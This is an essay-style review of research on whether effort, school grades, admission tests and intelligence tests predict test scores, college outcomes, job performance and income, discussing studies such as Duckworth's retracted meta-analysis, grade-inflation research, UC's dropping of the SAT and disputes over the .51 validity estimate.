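Someone who does not care about a test may score below their ability. *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing* (Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) seemed to show that this problem was large. It pooled experiments on 2,008 people in which researchers offered some participants money or other rewards for doing well on an intelligence test. Rewards raised scores by .64 standard deviations, or nearly 10 IQ points, and by more among people with below-average IQs.

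Duckworth and colleagues retracted the paper in May 2025. It had included a 1978 study by the psychologist Stephen Breuning reporting that prizes such as record albums and portable radios raised children's IQs. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), a federal inquiry found in 1987 that Breuning had fabricated results in other work, and the journal withdrew the 1978 study in December 2024. Without that study, the pooled effect was smaller but still statistically significant, but all four checks now showed strong signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones. After correcting for this bias, Duckworth and colleagues got an effect of .16, or about 2.4 IQ points, and could no longer rule out zero.

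New experiments also point to a small effect. *Is trying harder enough?* cites trials by Bates and Gignac (2022) that found an effect of .17. In its own experiments, with 500 and 1,237 adults, half the participants could earn £2 by beating their first score on the paper-folding test. The offer increased the effort they said they would make, but the extra effort did not clearly improve their scores. The paper also shows why earlier surveys overstated the importance of effort. People who think they did well on a test apparently conclude that they tried hard. Ratings of effort made after the test correlated .24 with scores, but ratings of intended effort made beforehand correlated only .03.

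*Is trying harder enough?* goes too far in concluding that effort has no effect. In its larger experiment, one standard deviation more effort raised scores by an estimated .27 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −.07 to .62. That range includes zero, but also an effect of nine IQ points. The participants were adults who had volunteered for paid online studies, so most were probably trying already.

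In *Measuring Success in Education*, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2019) offered pupils at two American and four Shanghai high schools rewards for effort on a test. The American pupils' scores rose substantially, but the Shanghai pupils' scores did not. Differences in motivation may therefore explain part of the gap between countries on tests that don't count for anything.

### Higher grades for the same work

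American high school grades have risen by 0.48 points on the four-point GPA scale since the mid-1980s, according to Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) in *Easy A's, Less Pay*. FutureEd's *New Evidence Highlights Potential Long-Term Costs of Grade Inflation* reports that standardised test scores have meanwhile stagnated or fallen, so most of the rise in grades probably reflects easier marking. Easier marking breaks measurement invariance, because the same knowledge now earns a higher grade than before.

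Denning and colleagues studied the effects of lenient grading using records of high school pupils in Los Angeles from 2004 to 2013 and in Maryland from 2013 to 2023. They predicted each pupil's grade in mathematics or English from that year's standardised test, the previous year's grades and test scores, absences and other information. A teacher's leniency is how far pupils' actual grades exceed their predicted grades, on average. If a teacher's pupils have a predicted average of 2.6 and an actual average of 2.9, the teacher's leniency is 0.3.

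A teacher might also appear lenient because they teach a skill that raises grades but not test scores, such as how to work in a group. To address this, Denning and colleagues separately measured how much each teacher improved pupils' later test scores and behaviour, and held these constant when estimating the effects of leniency. They also reasoned that pupils who had learned useful skills should do better in later years, but the pupils of lenient teachers did worse.

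This is good evidence that the figure does not reflect hidden good teaching, but weaker evidence that it does not reflect hidden bad teaching. Lenient teachers tended to be worse at raising test scores (correlations of −.41 in Los Angeles and −.31 in Maryland), and they may have had other weaknesses that the measures missed. If so, some of the harm would come from poor lessons rather than generous grades.

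Denning and colleagues estimated that having mathematics and English teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient for one year had small effects on each pupil. In Los Angeles, the next year's test scores fell by about .02 standard deviations, and the chance of graduating from high school within five years fell by 0.8 percentage points. In Maryland, the chance of graduating fell by only 0.1 percentage points, but college enrolment a year after high school fell by 0.6 points. Earnings were $56 to $145 a year lower over the first six years.

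The paper's headline figure is a loss of $213,872 in pupils' lifetime earnings for each year that one such teacher works, or about $2,300 for each of the teacher's roughly 92 pupils. This assumes that the percentage loss seen in the first six years continues for a whole career, which nobody has yet observed.

Leniency about passing had different effects. Some teachers were especially likely to raise an F to a D, whatever they did with higher grades. Pupils of these teachers were less likely to repeat a year, by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland, and slightly more likely to graduate from high school. Their later test scores did not change. In Maryland, more of them enrolled in two-year colleges but fewer completed a four-year degree, and a small gain in earnings faded after about three years.

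### When a score decides something

Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more its use distorts what it was supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law.

Schools can raise grades without pupils becoming more able. Pupils need passing grades for a diploma, and FutureEd describes a 2025 survey in which teachers complained that administrators pressed them to ban zeros and allow unlimited retakes. When teachers pass more pupils, the graduation rate rises without any improvement in test scores. SAT coaching, which students pay for only because colleges use the scores, can also inflate results, but by much less. One reason may be that a teacher can simply change a grade, while a coach has to get the student to answer questions that neither of them has seen. Developers of AI models have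 a similar incentive to raise benchmark scores, and the test questions may have been in a model's training data.

Test preparation does not explain the Flynn effect, because most people who took the tests had no reason to prepare for them. It does not explain the lasting effect of schooling either. Norway did not lengthen compulsory education to raise conscripts' test scores, and the Scots who took tests at 70 had nothing to gain from a high score. Lack of effort, by contrast, is worst when nothing depends on the result. A school could make bored pupils try harder by attaching consequences to a test, but that would also give them and their teachers a reason to drill for it.

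## Do admission tests or school grades better predict success at college?

Lenient marking and coaching can raise results without raising ability, so an admissions office has reason to doubt both school grades and test scores. It still needs to know which better predicts how applicants will do at college. Two large American studies reached opposite conclusions.

Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, studied 14,620 students who entered several Ivy-Plus colleges (the eight Ivy League universities, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) between 2017 and 2023. Among students of similar backgrounds, those with a perfect SAT score of 1600 had a first-year GPA about 0.43 points higher than those with 1200, roughly the gap between a B+ and an A−. Students with a high school GPA of 4.0 did less than 0.1 points better than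 those with 3.2. On average, college grades rose four times as much with each standard deviation of test scores as with each standard deviation of high school grades. Without adjusting for background, test scores explained 19% of the variation in college grades and high school grades explained 5%. The two together still explained only 19%.

Elaine Allensworth and Kallie Clark of the University of Chicago followed students who graduated from Chicago's public high schools between 2006 and 2009 and went straight to four-year colleges. High school GPA predicted college graduation five times as strongly as ACT scores did, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Research Finds that High School GPAs Are Stronger Predictors of College Graduation* (2020). After adjusting for students' backgrounds and differences between colleges, Allensworth and Clark found that the chance of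 graduating ranged from 20% for students with a GPA below 1.5 to about 80% for those with 3.75 or higher. At many high schools, ACT scores had no connection with college graduation.

### How both results can be true

The studies predicted different outcomes. First-year grades depend heavily on how well prepared a student is. Graduating requires attending class, handing in work and paying the bills for four years or more, and high school grades already partly reflect the first two. At the Dutch school that Borghans and colleagues studied, conscientious pupils got better grades but not better test scores. Nearly all Ivy-Plus students graduate, so a study of graduation there would have found little variation to predict.

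The students were also very different. The Chicago group included people with GPAs below 1.5, whom an Ivy-Plus college would never admit. Many of the students it does admit have GPAs close to the maximum of 4.0, which hides differences between them. Suppose school grades and test scores each correlate .50 with college grades among all applicants. If admission cuts the spread of school grades to a third of what it was and the spread of test scores to 60%, the usual formula for range restriction gives correlations of .19 and .33 among the students who get in. Test scores then look like a much better predictor, even though the two measures predict equally well among all applicants.

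Range restriction of this simple kind lowers correlations but does not make a straight line less steep, so it cannot by itself explain the fourfold difference in slopes, but selection on several things at once can. Suppose a college rates applicants from 1 to 10 on both school grades and letters of recommendation, and admits anyone whose total is at least 15. Suppose also that the two ratings are unrelated, that every rating is equally common, and that both matter equally for college work. Applicants with a 6 for grades get in only with a 9 or 10 for letters, so those admitted have an average total of 15.5. Applicants with a 10 for grades need only a 5 for letters, and those admitted have an average total of 17.5. A four-point difference in grades therefore goes with a four-point difference in average total among applicants, but only a two-point difference among admitted students.

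In *University of California admissions and the SAT*, Rothstein (2026) compares this to professional basketball, where height matters less than one might expect because short players reach the top league only if they are exceptional. The more weight a college gives to a measure, the weaker that measure will look among its students. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that it would not affect the comparison if it distorted both slopes in the same way. If Ivy-Plus colleges gave more weight to school grades than to test scores, the real advantage of test scores is less than fourfold.

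Differences between high schools also matter. When Friedman and colleagues compared students from the same high school, a one standard deviation increase in test scores was associated with a gain of 0.215 grade points, compared with 0.092 for high school grades. The gain for test scores was therefore a little over twice that for grades, down from about four times. A common test helps most at colleges that recruit nationally, because they have to compare As from thousands of schools. But in Chicago, GPA predicted graduation about equally well whichever high school a student came from, so differences in marking cannot have made grades useless as a predictor there.

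A very selective college that wants to predict first-year grades therefore has good reason to look at test scores. A college that admits a wide range of students and worries about how many will finish should pay more attention to high school grades.

### Prediction beyond general ability

The SAT and ACT correlate about .8 with general ability (g), but they seem to predict college grades at least partly by measuring something else. Coyle and Pillow (2008), in *SAT and ACT Predict College GPA After Removing g*, used data from 161 university students and a national survey of 8,984 young people. They estimated g from other mental tests and split each admission score into a part that g explained and a remainder. The remainder generally predicted college grades, and in three of their four models it did so about as well as the full score.

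Burgoyne, Stec and colleagues (2023), in *The ACT Predicts Academic Performance*, found the same with 182 students on two introductory psychology courses. Their estimate of g explained 6% to 7% of the variation in students' average marks on the course tests. Adding ACT scores explained another 19 to 21 percentage points. The researchers tested whether conscientiousness, grit, self-control, interest in the course or knowledge of psychology on the first day accounted for the ACT result, and none did.

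Part of the ACT remainder may still be general ability. Burgoyne and colleagues estimated g from four short tests that took 21 minutes in total, and short tests miss some of the ability that longer ones would measure. A second analysis reduced this problem by allowing for measurement error in the short tests, and it found that g and the ACT remainder predicted final exam scores about equally well.

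It is therefore fair to call the SAT and ACT intelligence tests, in the sense that most of the variation in their scores reflects g. In the psychology study, the ACT had a loading of .81 on g, so g accounted for about 66% of the variation (.81²). But the tests' success at predicting grades is not good evidence that intelligence is what matters at college. Some of that success probably comes from skills that students learn at school, such as reading a difficult passage quickly, though nobody has yet identified which skills.

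### Are the tests fair to disadvantaged students?

Students from poorer families get lower SAT scores on average. Critics argue that this makes the tests unfair, since richer families can pay for coaching. If coaching inflated richer students' scores, poorer students with the same scores should be better prepared and do better at college.

Friedman and colleagues found that admission tests slightly overestimated how well students from disadvantaged or underrepresented groups would do at college. Among students with an SAT score of 1400, those from less advantaged high schools had a first-year GPA 0.03 points lower than other students, a difference small enough to be chance. The gap was 0.04 for students from low-income families, 0.07 for those whose parents had not been to college and 0.11 for those from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups.

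That rules out one kind of unfairness, but college grades are not a neutral standard either. Suppose a lack of coaching lowers a student's SAT score by 50 points. At the rate Friedman and colleagues found, the student should get a GPA about 0.05 points higher than others with the same score. If the student also has to take a paid job that lowers their GPA by 0.05, their GPA will match that of others with the same score, and the test will look fair.

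Rothstein, an economist at Berkeley, raises a different objection, that the SAT predicts college grades largely because it reflects family income. He points out that the price of a family's car or a student's familiarity with the rules of lacrosse would also predict grades, but nobody would admit students on that basis.

The data from the Ivy-Plus colleges partly support him. Before adjusting for background, 100 extra SAT points go with a first-year GPA that is 0.17 higher. Among students with similar backgrounds, the difference is 0.11, so about 60% of the test's predictive power remains. The slope for high school GPA hardly changes after the adjustment. Not all of the drop for the SAT is due to family background, because the adjustment also covers factors such as athletic recruitment. The SAT therefore reflects background more than school grades do, but it contains a good deal of information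 that background does not.

A college could try to use only that information by judging each score against the applicant's circumstances. Rothstein doubts that public universities in California can do this, because state law and a 2023 Supreme Court decision forbid them to consider race, and the federal government has argued that adjusting for income to offset racial gaps is also illegal.

Supporters of testing reply that the tests can help disadvantaged students. A study of Dartmouth College by Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine found that when scores were optional, some disadvantaged applicants withheld scores that would have improved their chances. Rothstein answers that others got in only because they could hide low scores. From the study's figures, he estimates that requiring scores would raise the admission rate of high-scoring disadvantaged applicants by 1.6 percentage points and lower that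 of low-scoring ones by 0.8. If there are three low scorers for every high scorer, then among 100 high scorers and 300 low scorers, a requirement would admit 1.6 more of the high scorers and 2.4 fewer of the low scorers, so fewer disadvantaged students would get in overall. This result depends on the ratio, which Rothstein had to infer because the study did not report the numbers.

### Predicting grades and choosing a class

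Even a test that greatly improves predictions may do little to improve the class a college admits. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, using 13,092 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. They predicted each applicant's grades in the required economics and statistics courses, with and without scores on the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. They then simulated admitting the top 20% of applicants under each set of predictions.

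| Other information used | Variation in grades explained, without and with the GRE | Average GPA of the class, without and with the GRE | Decisions that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| College GPA and strength of the college | 18%, 35% | 3.58, 3.63 | 13.4% |
| Full application, including transcripts, letters and essays | 24%, 35% | 3.62, 3.64 | 9.5% |

In the first row, adding the GRE nearly doubles the variation explained but raises the class's average GPA by only 0.05. Most applicants are so strong or so weak that the decision is the same with or without it. When the GRE does change a decision, the college usually swaps one applicant near the cutoff for another who is nearly as good.

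The share of variation explained also exaggerates the benefit, because it is the square of the correlation. For normally distributed scores, the quality of the chosen class rises in proportion to the correlation itself. Going from 18% to 35% nearly doubles the share explained, but the correlation rises only from .43 to .59, so the class's advantage over a randomly chosen one grows by 38%.

The figure of 0.05 may not hold at every college. Gaebler and colleagues had real grades only for the 2,159 applicants who enrolled and estimated the rest, although they got similar results from enrolled students alone. Grades in the two courses also varied little, with most students getting a B+ or an A−. A university whose first-year students are failing calculus is more concerned with its weakest students than with the class average, and a master's programme where almost nobody gets less than a B− provides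 little evidence about such students.

### The University of California

In 2020 a faculty task force at the University of California (UC) recommended keeping the SAT and ACT. It had found that test scores predicted first-year grades better than high school GPA did, with standardised slopes of .38 for test scores and .22 for GPA. The regents, who govern UC, voted unanimously to drop the tests anyway, according to Piedmont Exedra's *A new review of the SAT at University of California is coming*.

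Rothstein considers the task force's finding unreliable because the task force pooled campuses with different marking standards and did not correct for selection. If UC had relied mainly on high school GPA when admitting students, the missing correction would have made GPA look like a weaker predictor than it was. He adds that among students of similar backgrounds, the SAT was the weaker predictor even in the task force's analysis. But the slopes he cites for that comparison are equal, at .34 for both measures.

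The task force had warned that without the tests, fewer students might return for a second year and first-year grades might fall. Zinshteyn (2026) reports in *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* that neither happened. Average first-year GPA has risen since 2021, though easier marking could explain that. The University of California's *Undergraduate admissions policies* reports that a record 93% of students return for a second year and a record 74% graduate within four years.

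UC's most selective campuses have also become more diverse. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of admitted students from underrepresented minorities rose from 22% to 26% at UCLA and from 20% to 26% at Berkeley, according to Daily Bruin's *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (2026). The rise at Berkeley began with the class that entered in 2020, a year before the first class admitted without test scores. Rothstein suggests this was because the admissions director had already moved test scores to the end of the form that application readers use.

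Applerouth, a test preparation company, reports that 1 in 200 new students at UC San Diego needed remedial mathematics in 2020 and 1 in 8 in 2025. Some of the students who needed it had earned high grades in advanced mathematics at school, according to a letter to the regents on the website of the California State Senate (2026). A mathematics test would probably have revealed the problem that their grades hid.

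Rothstein blames a national decline in mathematics. The average American eighth-grader today would have been at about the 35th percentile in 2013. But if scores are normally distributed, a uniform decline of that size would raise the share of very weak students only from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 70, so something else must have contributed. The pandemic may have hurt some pupils far more than others, as Rothstein argues, and San Diego may have admitted more students whom it would have rejected on their test scores. Rothstein also notes that enrolment in precalculus has doubled at the University of Southern California, but that university does not require test scores either, so the comparison is weak evidence that UC's policy is not to blame.

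Across UC, about 40% of the students who entered in 2025 took introductory calculus or a course leading up to it, and 84% of those passed with at least a C. UC has collected course results only since 2020, so nobody can compare these figures with results from before the change.

In May 2026, more than 2,000 UC faculty signed a letter asking the university to require tests again for applicants in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. More than 900 in the humanities and social sciences signed a similar letter in June. Zinshteyn notes that the signatories include former professors and that UC has about 26,000 faculty. One supporter, Berkeley professor Mina Aganagic, told KQED that admitting unprepared students harms them. She described students who had failed calculus three times because they were trying to make up several years of mathematics in one course.

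Better placement is another possible solution. Björn Birnir, who chairs the mathematics department at UC Santa Barbara and did not sign the letter, told Open Campus (2026) that students there who fail a placement test take catch-up courses at a community college. He said almost all of them do very well when they retake the test. This helps students already admitted, but it does not help an admissions office choose between applicants.

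Friedman and Rothstein gave evidence to the regents on 17 November 2026. Friedman said that students with high grades in school but low test scores are more likely to struggle at college, and that gaps in scores reflect unequal schooling. Rothstein replied that the SAT makes family background look like merit. Students at the November meeting urged the regents not to bring the tests back, according to Daily Bruin's *Regents hear public comment on testing, immigration enforcement concerns* (2026).

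The regents also asked about alternatives. One is the Smarter Balanced test, which California's public school pupils already take in eleventh grade. In a 2019 study cited by Rothstein, Michal Kurlaender and Kramer Cohen found that it predicted college performance as well as the SAT did, and that its top scorers were a more diverse group. A UC faculty board must report on testing by 12 February 2027, and the regents have asked for a recommendation by June. Until then UC will not consider SAT or ACT scores.

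## How well do grades and test scores predict performance at work?

Schools and colleges judge students largely by exams and essays, but most jobs involve neither, and some well-known critics have concluded that school results do not predict how well people work. In *Testing for Competence Rather Than for Intelligence* (1973), the Harvard psychologist David McClelland compared eight of his former Wesleyan University students who had earned straight As in the late 1940s with eight who had barely passed. By the early 1960s both groups included lawyers, doctors, research scientists and teachers, and he could not tell the two lists of careers apart. He advised employers to test people on samples of the work itself.

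In 2013 Laszlo Bock, Google's head of hiring, called college grades worthless for predicting job performance. According to *Does college GPA predict future job performance?* (Russiello, 2016), Bock's reason was that work is nothing like college. He was just as dismissive of test scores and of Google's famous interview brainteasers.

Neither man had strong evidence about employers in general. Suppose grades correlate .21 with career success, and McClelland's two groups had grades 1.5 standard deviations above and below average. The A students should then be about .63 standard deviations ahead in career success, but a comparison of eight people with eight others would fail to detect that difference about four times out of five. Google could compare grades with performance only among the people it had hired, which may have made grades look less useful than they were.

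### What college grades predict

Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2024) pooled the research on academic performance and work in *Making the grade?*. Across 114 samples, academic performance correlated .21 with job performance, so someone above average on one has about a 57% chance of being above average on the other. The correlation with performance in job training was .34, which raises the chance to 61%. That figure comes from only eight samples, but a higher correlation makes sense because training courses resemble school. Grades did not predict who would leave the job (a correlation of −.02 across 20 samples).

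These figures include a correction for measurement error in the job performance measures. If those measures had a reliability of around .60, which is typical, the observed correlation was only about .16.

The correlation between grades and job performance also varied widely. Van Iddekinge and colleagues estimated that 80% of the correlations lie between .04 and .37, after allowing for chance differences between samples. In about one setting in ten, then, the correlation is below .04 and grades are nearly useless as a predictor. Bock's claim could therefore have been true of Google but not of most other employers.

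The correlations varied mainly with how closely the academic work resembled the job. They were in the .30s and .40s for courses in a student's major, or for courses that assess what people will do at work, such as a trainee teacher's classroom practice. Grades also predicted performance better when applicants came from the same university or the same major, probably because they had faced similar marking standards. Official transcripts were better predictors than self-reported grades, and professors' ratings were better predictors than grades.

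Some researchers suspect that grade inflation has made grades less useful to employers. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2023) found in *Making the Grade?*, an earlier version of the analysis, that grades predicted job performance less well in recent years, but they attributed the decline to weaker study designs.

### How a correlation of .28 became .51

Intelligence tests long seemed to predict job performance far better than grades did. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) put the correlation between general ability and job performance at .51, which became the standard figure.

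The .51 figure came from an earlier analysis by John Hunter of 515 studies covering more than 32,000 workers. The US Employment Service had given the workers its General Aptitude Test Battery, and in most studies supervisors had rated their work. The figure is for jobs of medium complexity, which make up 62% of all jobs. The average observed correlation for these jobs was .28.

Hunter first corrected for measurement error in the supervisors' ratings. He assumed a reliability of .60, and dividing .28 by the square root of .60 gives .36.

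Hunter then corrected for range restriction. This requires the spread of test scores among the applicants for each job, which nobody had recorded, so he used the spread among workers pooled from all the jobs instead. The standard deviation within a typical job was only .67 times that of the pool, so u, the ratio of the pool's standard deviation to the job's, was about 1.5. Putting that into the usual formula raises the correlation from .36 to about .50, close to the published .51.

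Someone who scores above average on the test has an estimated 59% chance of being above average at the job before the corrections, and 67% after them. The correction for range restriction accounts for about two-thirds of the increase in the correlation.

### Were the workers already a selected group?

Sackett and colleagues accept Hunter's correction for measurement error but reject the one for range restriction. Employers in these studies did not use the test to hire anyone. Most of the workers took it after they were hired, and employers never saw the scores of the rest. Hiring could have narrowed the spread of scores to .67 of its original size only if the methods employers did use correlated at least .80 with the test.

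Ordinary hiring methods narrow the spread of ability far less than that. Unstructured interviews, for example, correlate about .38 with ability. If a company hires the half of its applicants who interview best, the spread of ability scores among those hired is still .95 of the spread among all applicants, and correcting for this raises a correlation of .36 to only .38.

Sackett and colleagues prefer an estimate of .31. Most of the drop from .51 comes from removing the correction for range restriction, which brings the figure back down to .36. The rest comes from including jobs of every complexity, later studies of the same test, and European studies.

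More recent data give an even lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, covers 40,740 workers in 153 samples from this century. The observed correlation was .16. The corrected correlation was .22, which includes an adjustment for range restriction only in predictive studies, where people are tested first and their performance is measured later. On these figures, an intelligence test predicts job performance about as well as college grades do.

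Critics reply that workers in any job have already been sorted by ability, whether or not anyone gave them a test. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers look for people who can reason and learn, and screen applicants on education, and that people tend to move into jobs that match their ability. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, add that companies dismiss weak workers and promote strong ones, which narrows the spread of ability from both ends. They also object that the test manual reports the actual spread in every sample. They say that if scores varied less within jobs than across the workforce, a correction is necessary whatever the cause.

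Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, also defend ability tests, but they doubt that the workers had sorted themselves into jobs by ability, because people judge their own ability poorly and only 4% of the studies covered jobs that required a degree. They concede that nobody has a solid explanation for Hunter's figure of .67.

Later data suggest that .67 was too low. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, applied Hunter's method to about 38,000 people from later studies of the same test. They estimated that scores varied only 6% more among applicants than among workers. They also cite a reanalysis of Hunter's studies that found .77 instead. Applicants for a particular job vary about 10% less than the whole workforce, and adjusting for that raises .77 to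 .86.

The table applies each of these figures to the correlation of .36 for jobs of medium complexity.

| Spread of workers' scores as a share of applicants' | Where the figure comes from | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | No range restriction | .36 |
| .94 | Later studies of the same test | .38 |
| .86 | Reanalysis of Hunter's studies, with the 10% adjustment | .41 |
| .74 | Hunter's figure, with the 10% adjustment | .46 |
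| .67 | Hunter's figure | .50 |

Records of applicants' scores for each job would settle the question, but neither side has them. Hunter's defenders have to assume that a pool of workers from many jobs resembles the applicants for each one. The studies rarely report how workers were hired, so Sackett and colleagues have to assume that employers mostly used methods only loosely related to ability.

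A 1984 review by Neal Schmitt and colleagues gives some support to the lower estimates. It found that ability tests correlated .34 with performance when current workers took them, .30 when applicants took them but employers ignored the scores, and .26 when employers used the scores to hire. If current workers were as narrowly selected as people hired on the test, their correlation should have been closer to .26. Together with the later data, this makes a correlation of about .4 more believable than .51 for the jobs that Hunter studied.

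Critics also suspected that studies from this century were biased, because researchers often publish them to show that a new test improves on ability tests. Sackett and colleagues checked and found no difference between studies that reported such an improvement and those that did not. The dispute continues, and several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

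### Does ability matter more in complex jobs?

Kulikowski also objects that this is "comparing apples and oranges", because the .51 was for jobs of medium complexity and the .31 was for all jobs. Schmidt and Hunter had reported corrected correlations ranging from .58 for professional and managerial jobs down to .23 for unskilled ones. An average across all jobs could therefore be low even if the correlation is high in the jobs where good hiring matters most.

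However, the difference in jobs explains little of the drop. When corrected only for measurement error, the correlation in Hunter's studies is .36 for jobs of medium complexity and .32 for all jobs.

The link with complexity is also weaker in later research. Richardson and Norgate compare the observed correlations in the older Employment Service studies with those in 264 newer ones:

| Type of job | Older studies | Newer studies |
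|---|---|---|
| Feeding machines and similar work (cannery worker) | .14 | .19 |
| Low complexity (assembler, forklift driver) | .20 | .18 |
| Medium complexity (car mechanic, high school teacher) | .27 | .21 |
| High complexity (biologist, food store manager) | .30 | .25 |
| Precision set-up work (machinist, cabinetmaker) | .31 | .15 |

In the newer studies, ability still predicted performance somewhat better in high-complexity jobs than in low-complexity ones, so Richardson and Norgate exaggerate slightly when they call the correlations "remarkably uniform". But the correlations no longer rise steeply with job complexity, as they did in the older studies, and precision set-up work now has the lowest correlation instead of the highest.

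Cucina and Hayes find the falling estimates paradoxical. American jobs have become more complex since the 1970s, so ability should predict performance better than it used to. Sackett's group has suggested that the estimates fell because fewer people now work in manufacturing and jobs involve more cooperation, which depends less on reasoning. Ones and Viswesvaran point out that this explanation came after the result, and they expect technology to have made reasoning more important.

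### Can supervisors judge performance?

Most of these correlations depend on supervisors' ratings, and Richardson and Norgate doubt that the ratings measure performance well. They cite research in which workers' height, attractiveness and ethnicity influenced supervisors' judgments. In a study of salespeople, general ability correlated .40 with supervisors' ratings but only .04 with actual sales.

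The correction for measurement error also depends on how reliable the ratings are assumed to be. Hunter used a reliability of .60, which reflects how closely two supervisors agree about the same worker. But supervisors may disagree because they see different parts of the job, which isn't measurement error. A single supervisor who rates the same worker twice is much more consistent, with a reliability of about .86. Hunter's value raises the observed correlation from .28 to .36, while .86 raises it only to .30. A National Academy of Sciences committee preferred .80, which gives .31.

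Cucina and Hayes agree that ratings are a poor measure, but they conclude that ratings understate the importance of ability. In another set of studies that Hunter collected, ability correlated .27 with supervisors' ratings and .49 with hands-on tests, in which people carry out parts of the job while an examiner watches. Neither figure includes a correction for range restriction, so the gap does not depend on the disputed method. Cucina and Hayes also report that supervisors' ratings correlate only about .20 with scores on work simulations, so the two are not interchangeable measures of performance.

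Hands-on tests show only what people can do for a short time under observation, while ratings are supposed to reflect what they do from day to day, including whether they turn up on time and help their colleagues. Hands-on tests also resemble exams, which may be one reason ability predicts them well. An employer worried about technical mistakes should give more weight to the .49 for hands-on tests, and one worried about reliability and teamwork should give more weight to the .27 for ratings.

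### Interviews and job knowledge tests

Sackett and colleagues revised the estimates of how well other hiring methods predict job performance, and nearly all the estimates fell. The estimate for ability tests fell more than those for structured interviews and job knowledge tests, which now rank above ability tests.

| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 |
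| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 |
| General ability test | .51 | .31 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | .31 | .19 |

In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by set rules. A job knowledge test might ask an accountant about tax law. By these estimates, both predict job performance about twice as well as overall college grades do (.21).

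Structured interviews and job knowledge tests are not always practical. Kulikowski points out that a company can buy a ready-made ability test, but has to design structured interviews for each job and train people to conduct them. There is also less evidence on structured interviews, which were studied in 7,864 people, compared with 88,894 for ability tests. Job knowledge tests are little use for choosing beginners, who have not yet learned the job. Cucina and Hayes add that job knowledge correlates about .50 with general ability, so an employer who replaces an ability test with a knowledge test is still partly selecting for ability.

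Knowledge tests, like grades, predict performance best when their content is close to the job. Across 164 studies, knowledge tests of all kinds had an average observed correlation of .22 with job performance. The average was .31 in the 59 studies that used a test written for the specific job. The evidence therefore supports McClelland's advice to test people on the work itself more than it supports his dismissal of grades.

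### Hiring the top fifth by grades

Suppose a company has 500 applicants for 100 similar jobs and hires the 100 with the highest college grades. If grades are normally distributed, the grades of those hired will average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. If grades correlate .21 with job performance, the expected performance of those hired is about .29 standard deviations above the applicant mean (.21 × 1.40).

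About 62 of the 100 will perform better than the average applicant would have, compared with 50 if the company had hired at random. About 29 will come from the fifth of applicants who would have performed best, compared with 20 under random hiring. But the company will also have rejected about 188 people who would have been above average, or 47% of those it turned down.

The next table shows how these results change with the correlation when a company hires the top fifth on each measure.

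| Measure used to hire the top fifth | r | Hires who perform above average | Hires from the best fifth of performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| Grades, where they predict poorly | .04 | 52% | 22% |
| Grades, on average | .21 | 62% | 29% |
| Grades, where they predict well | .37 | 71% | 37% |
| Structured interview | .42 | 74% | 39% |
| Ability test, by the 1998 estimate | .51 | 79% | 44% |

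Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for turning such gains into money:

yearly gain per hire = r × average score of those hired × standard deviation of the value of a year's work

The people hired score an average of 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Schmidt and Hunter estimate that the standard deviation of the value of a year's work is at least 40% of the average salary, and in a job that pays $40,000, 40% is $16,000. If grades correlate .21 with performance, choosing by grades gains the company about .21 × 1.40 × $16,000, or $4,700 per hire per year. The gain is about $900 if the correlation is .04 and $8,300 if it is .37.

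For 100 hires, the average figure comes to $470,000 a year, from information that applicants can supply at almost no cost. This estimate depends on the workers whom supervisors rate highly producing more, which the study of salespeople gives some reason to doubt. It also depends on everyone who receives an offer accepting it. If the applicants with the best grades take jobs elsewhere, the company will go further down its list and gain less.

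## How well do grades and test scores predict income and other life outcomes?

Supervisors' ratings show how someone does in one job, so to study whole careers, researchers test people in childhood or adolescence and find out years later how long they stayed in education, what work they do and how much they earn. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Strenze pooled 85 such datasets, mostly American. To limit range restriction, Strenze excluded studies that covered only college students, one profession or one employer.

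The table gives the average observed correlations. The figures in brackets are corrected, mainly for measurement error. Occupational status is a job's place on a scale of prestige. Parents' status combines their education, occupations, and income or possessions.

| Measured in youth | Education | Occupational status | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .48 (.56) | .36 (.43) | .16 (.20) |
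| School grades | .47 (.53) | .33 (.37) | .08 (.09) |
| Parents' status | .44 (.55) | .31 (.38) | .14 (.18) |

By the corrected figures, someone of above-average intelligence has a 69% chance of getting more education than average, a 64% chance of an above-average occupation and a 56% chance of an above-average income. For someone with above-average grades, the chances are 68%, 62% and 53%. School results are therefore clearly related to later education and occupation, contrary to popular belief, though high school grades are almost unrelated to income.

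The link between grades and income looks weak partly because of how researchers measure it. Strenze acknowledges that the same grade average can mean different things at different schools. Girls also tend to get better grades than boys, but women earn less than men, so pooling the sexes lowers the correlation between grades and income. In another meta-analysis that Strenze cites, being male correlates .18 with income. If being male correlates −.15 with grades, pooling lowers the correlation by about .03.

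### Why income is hard to predict

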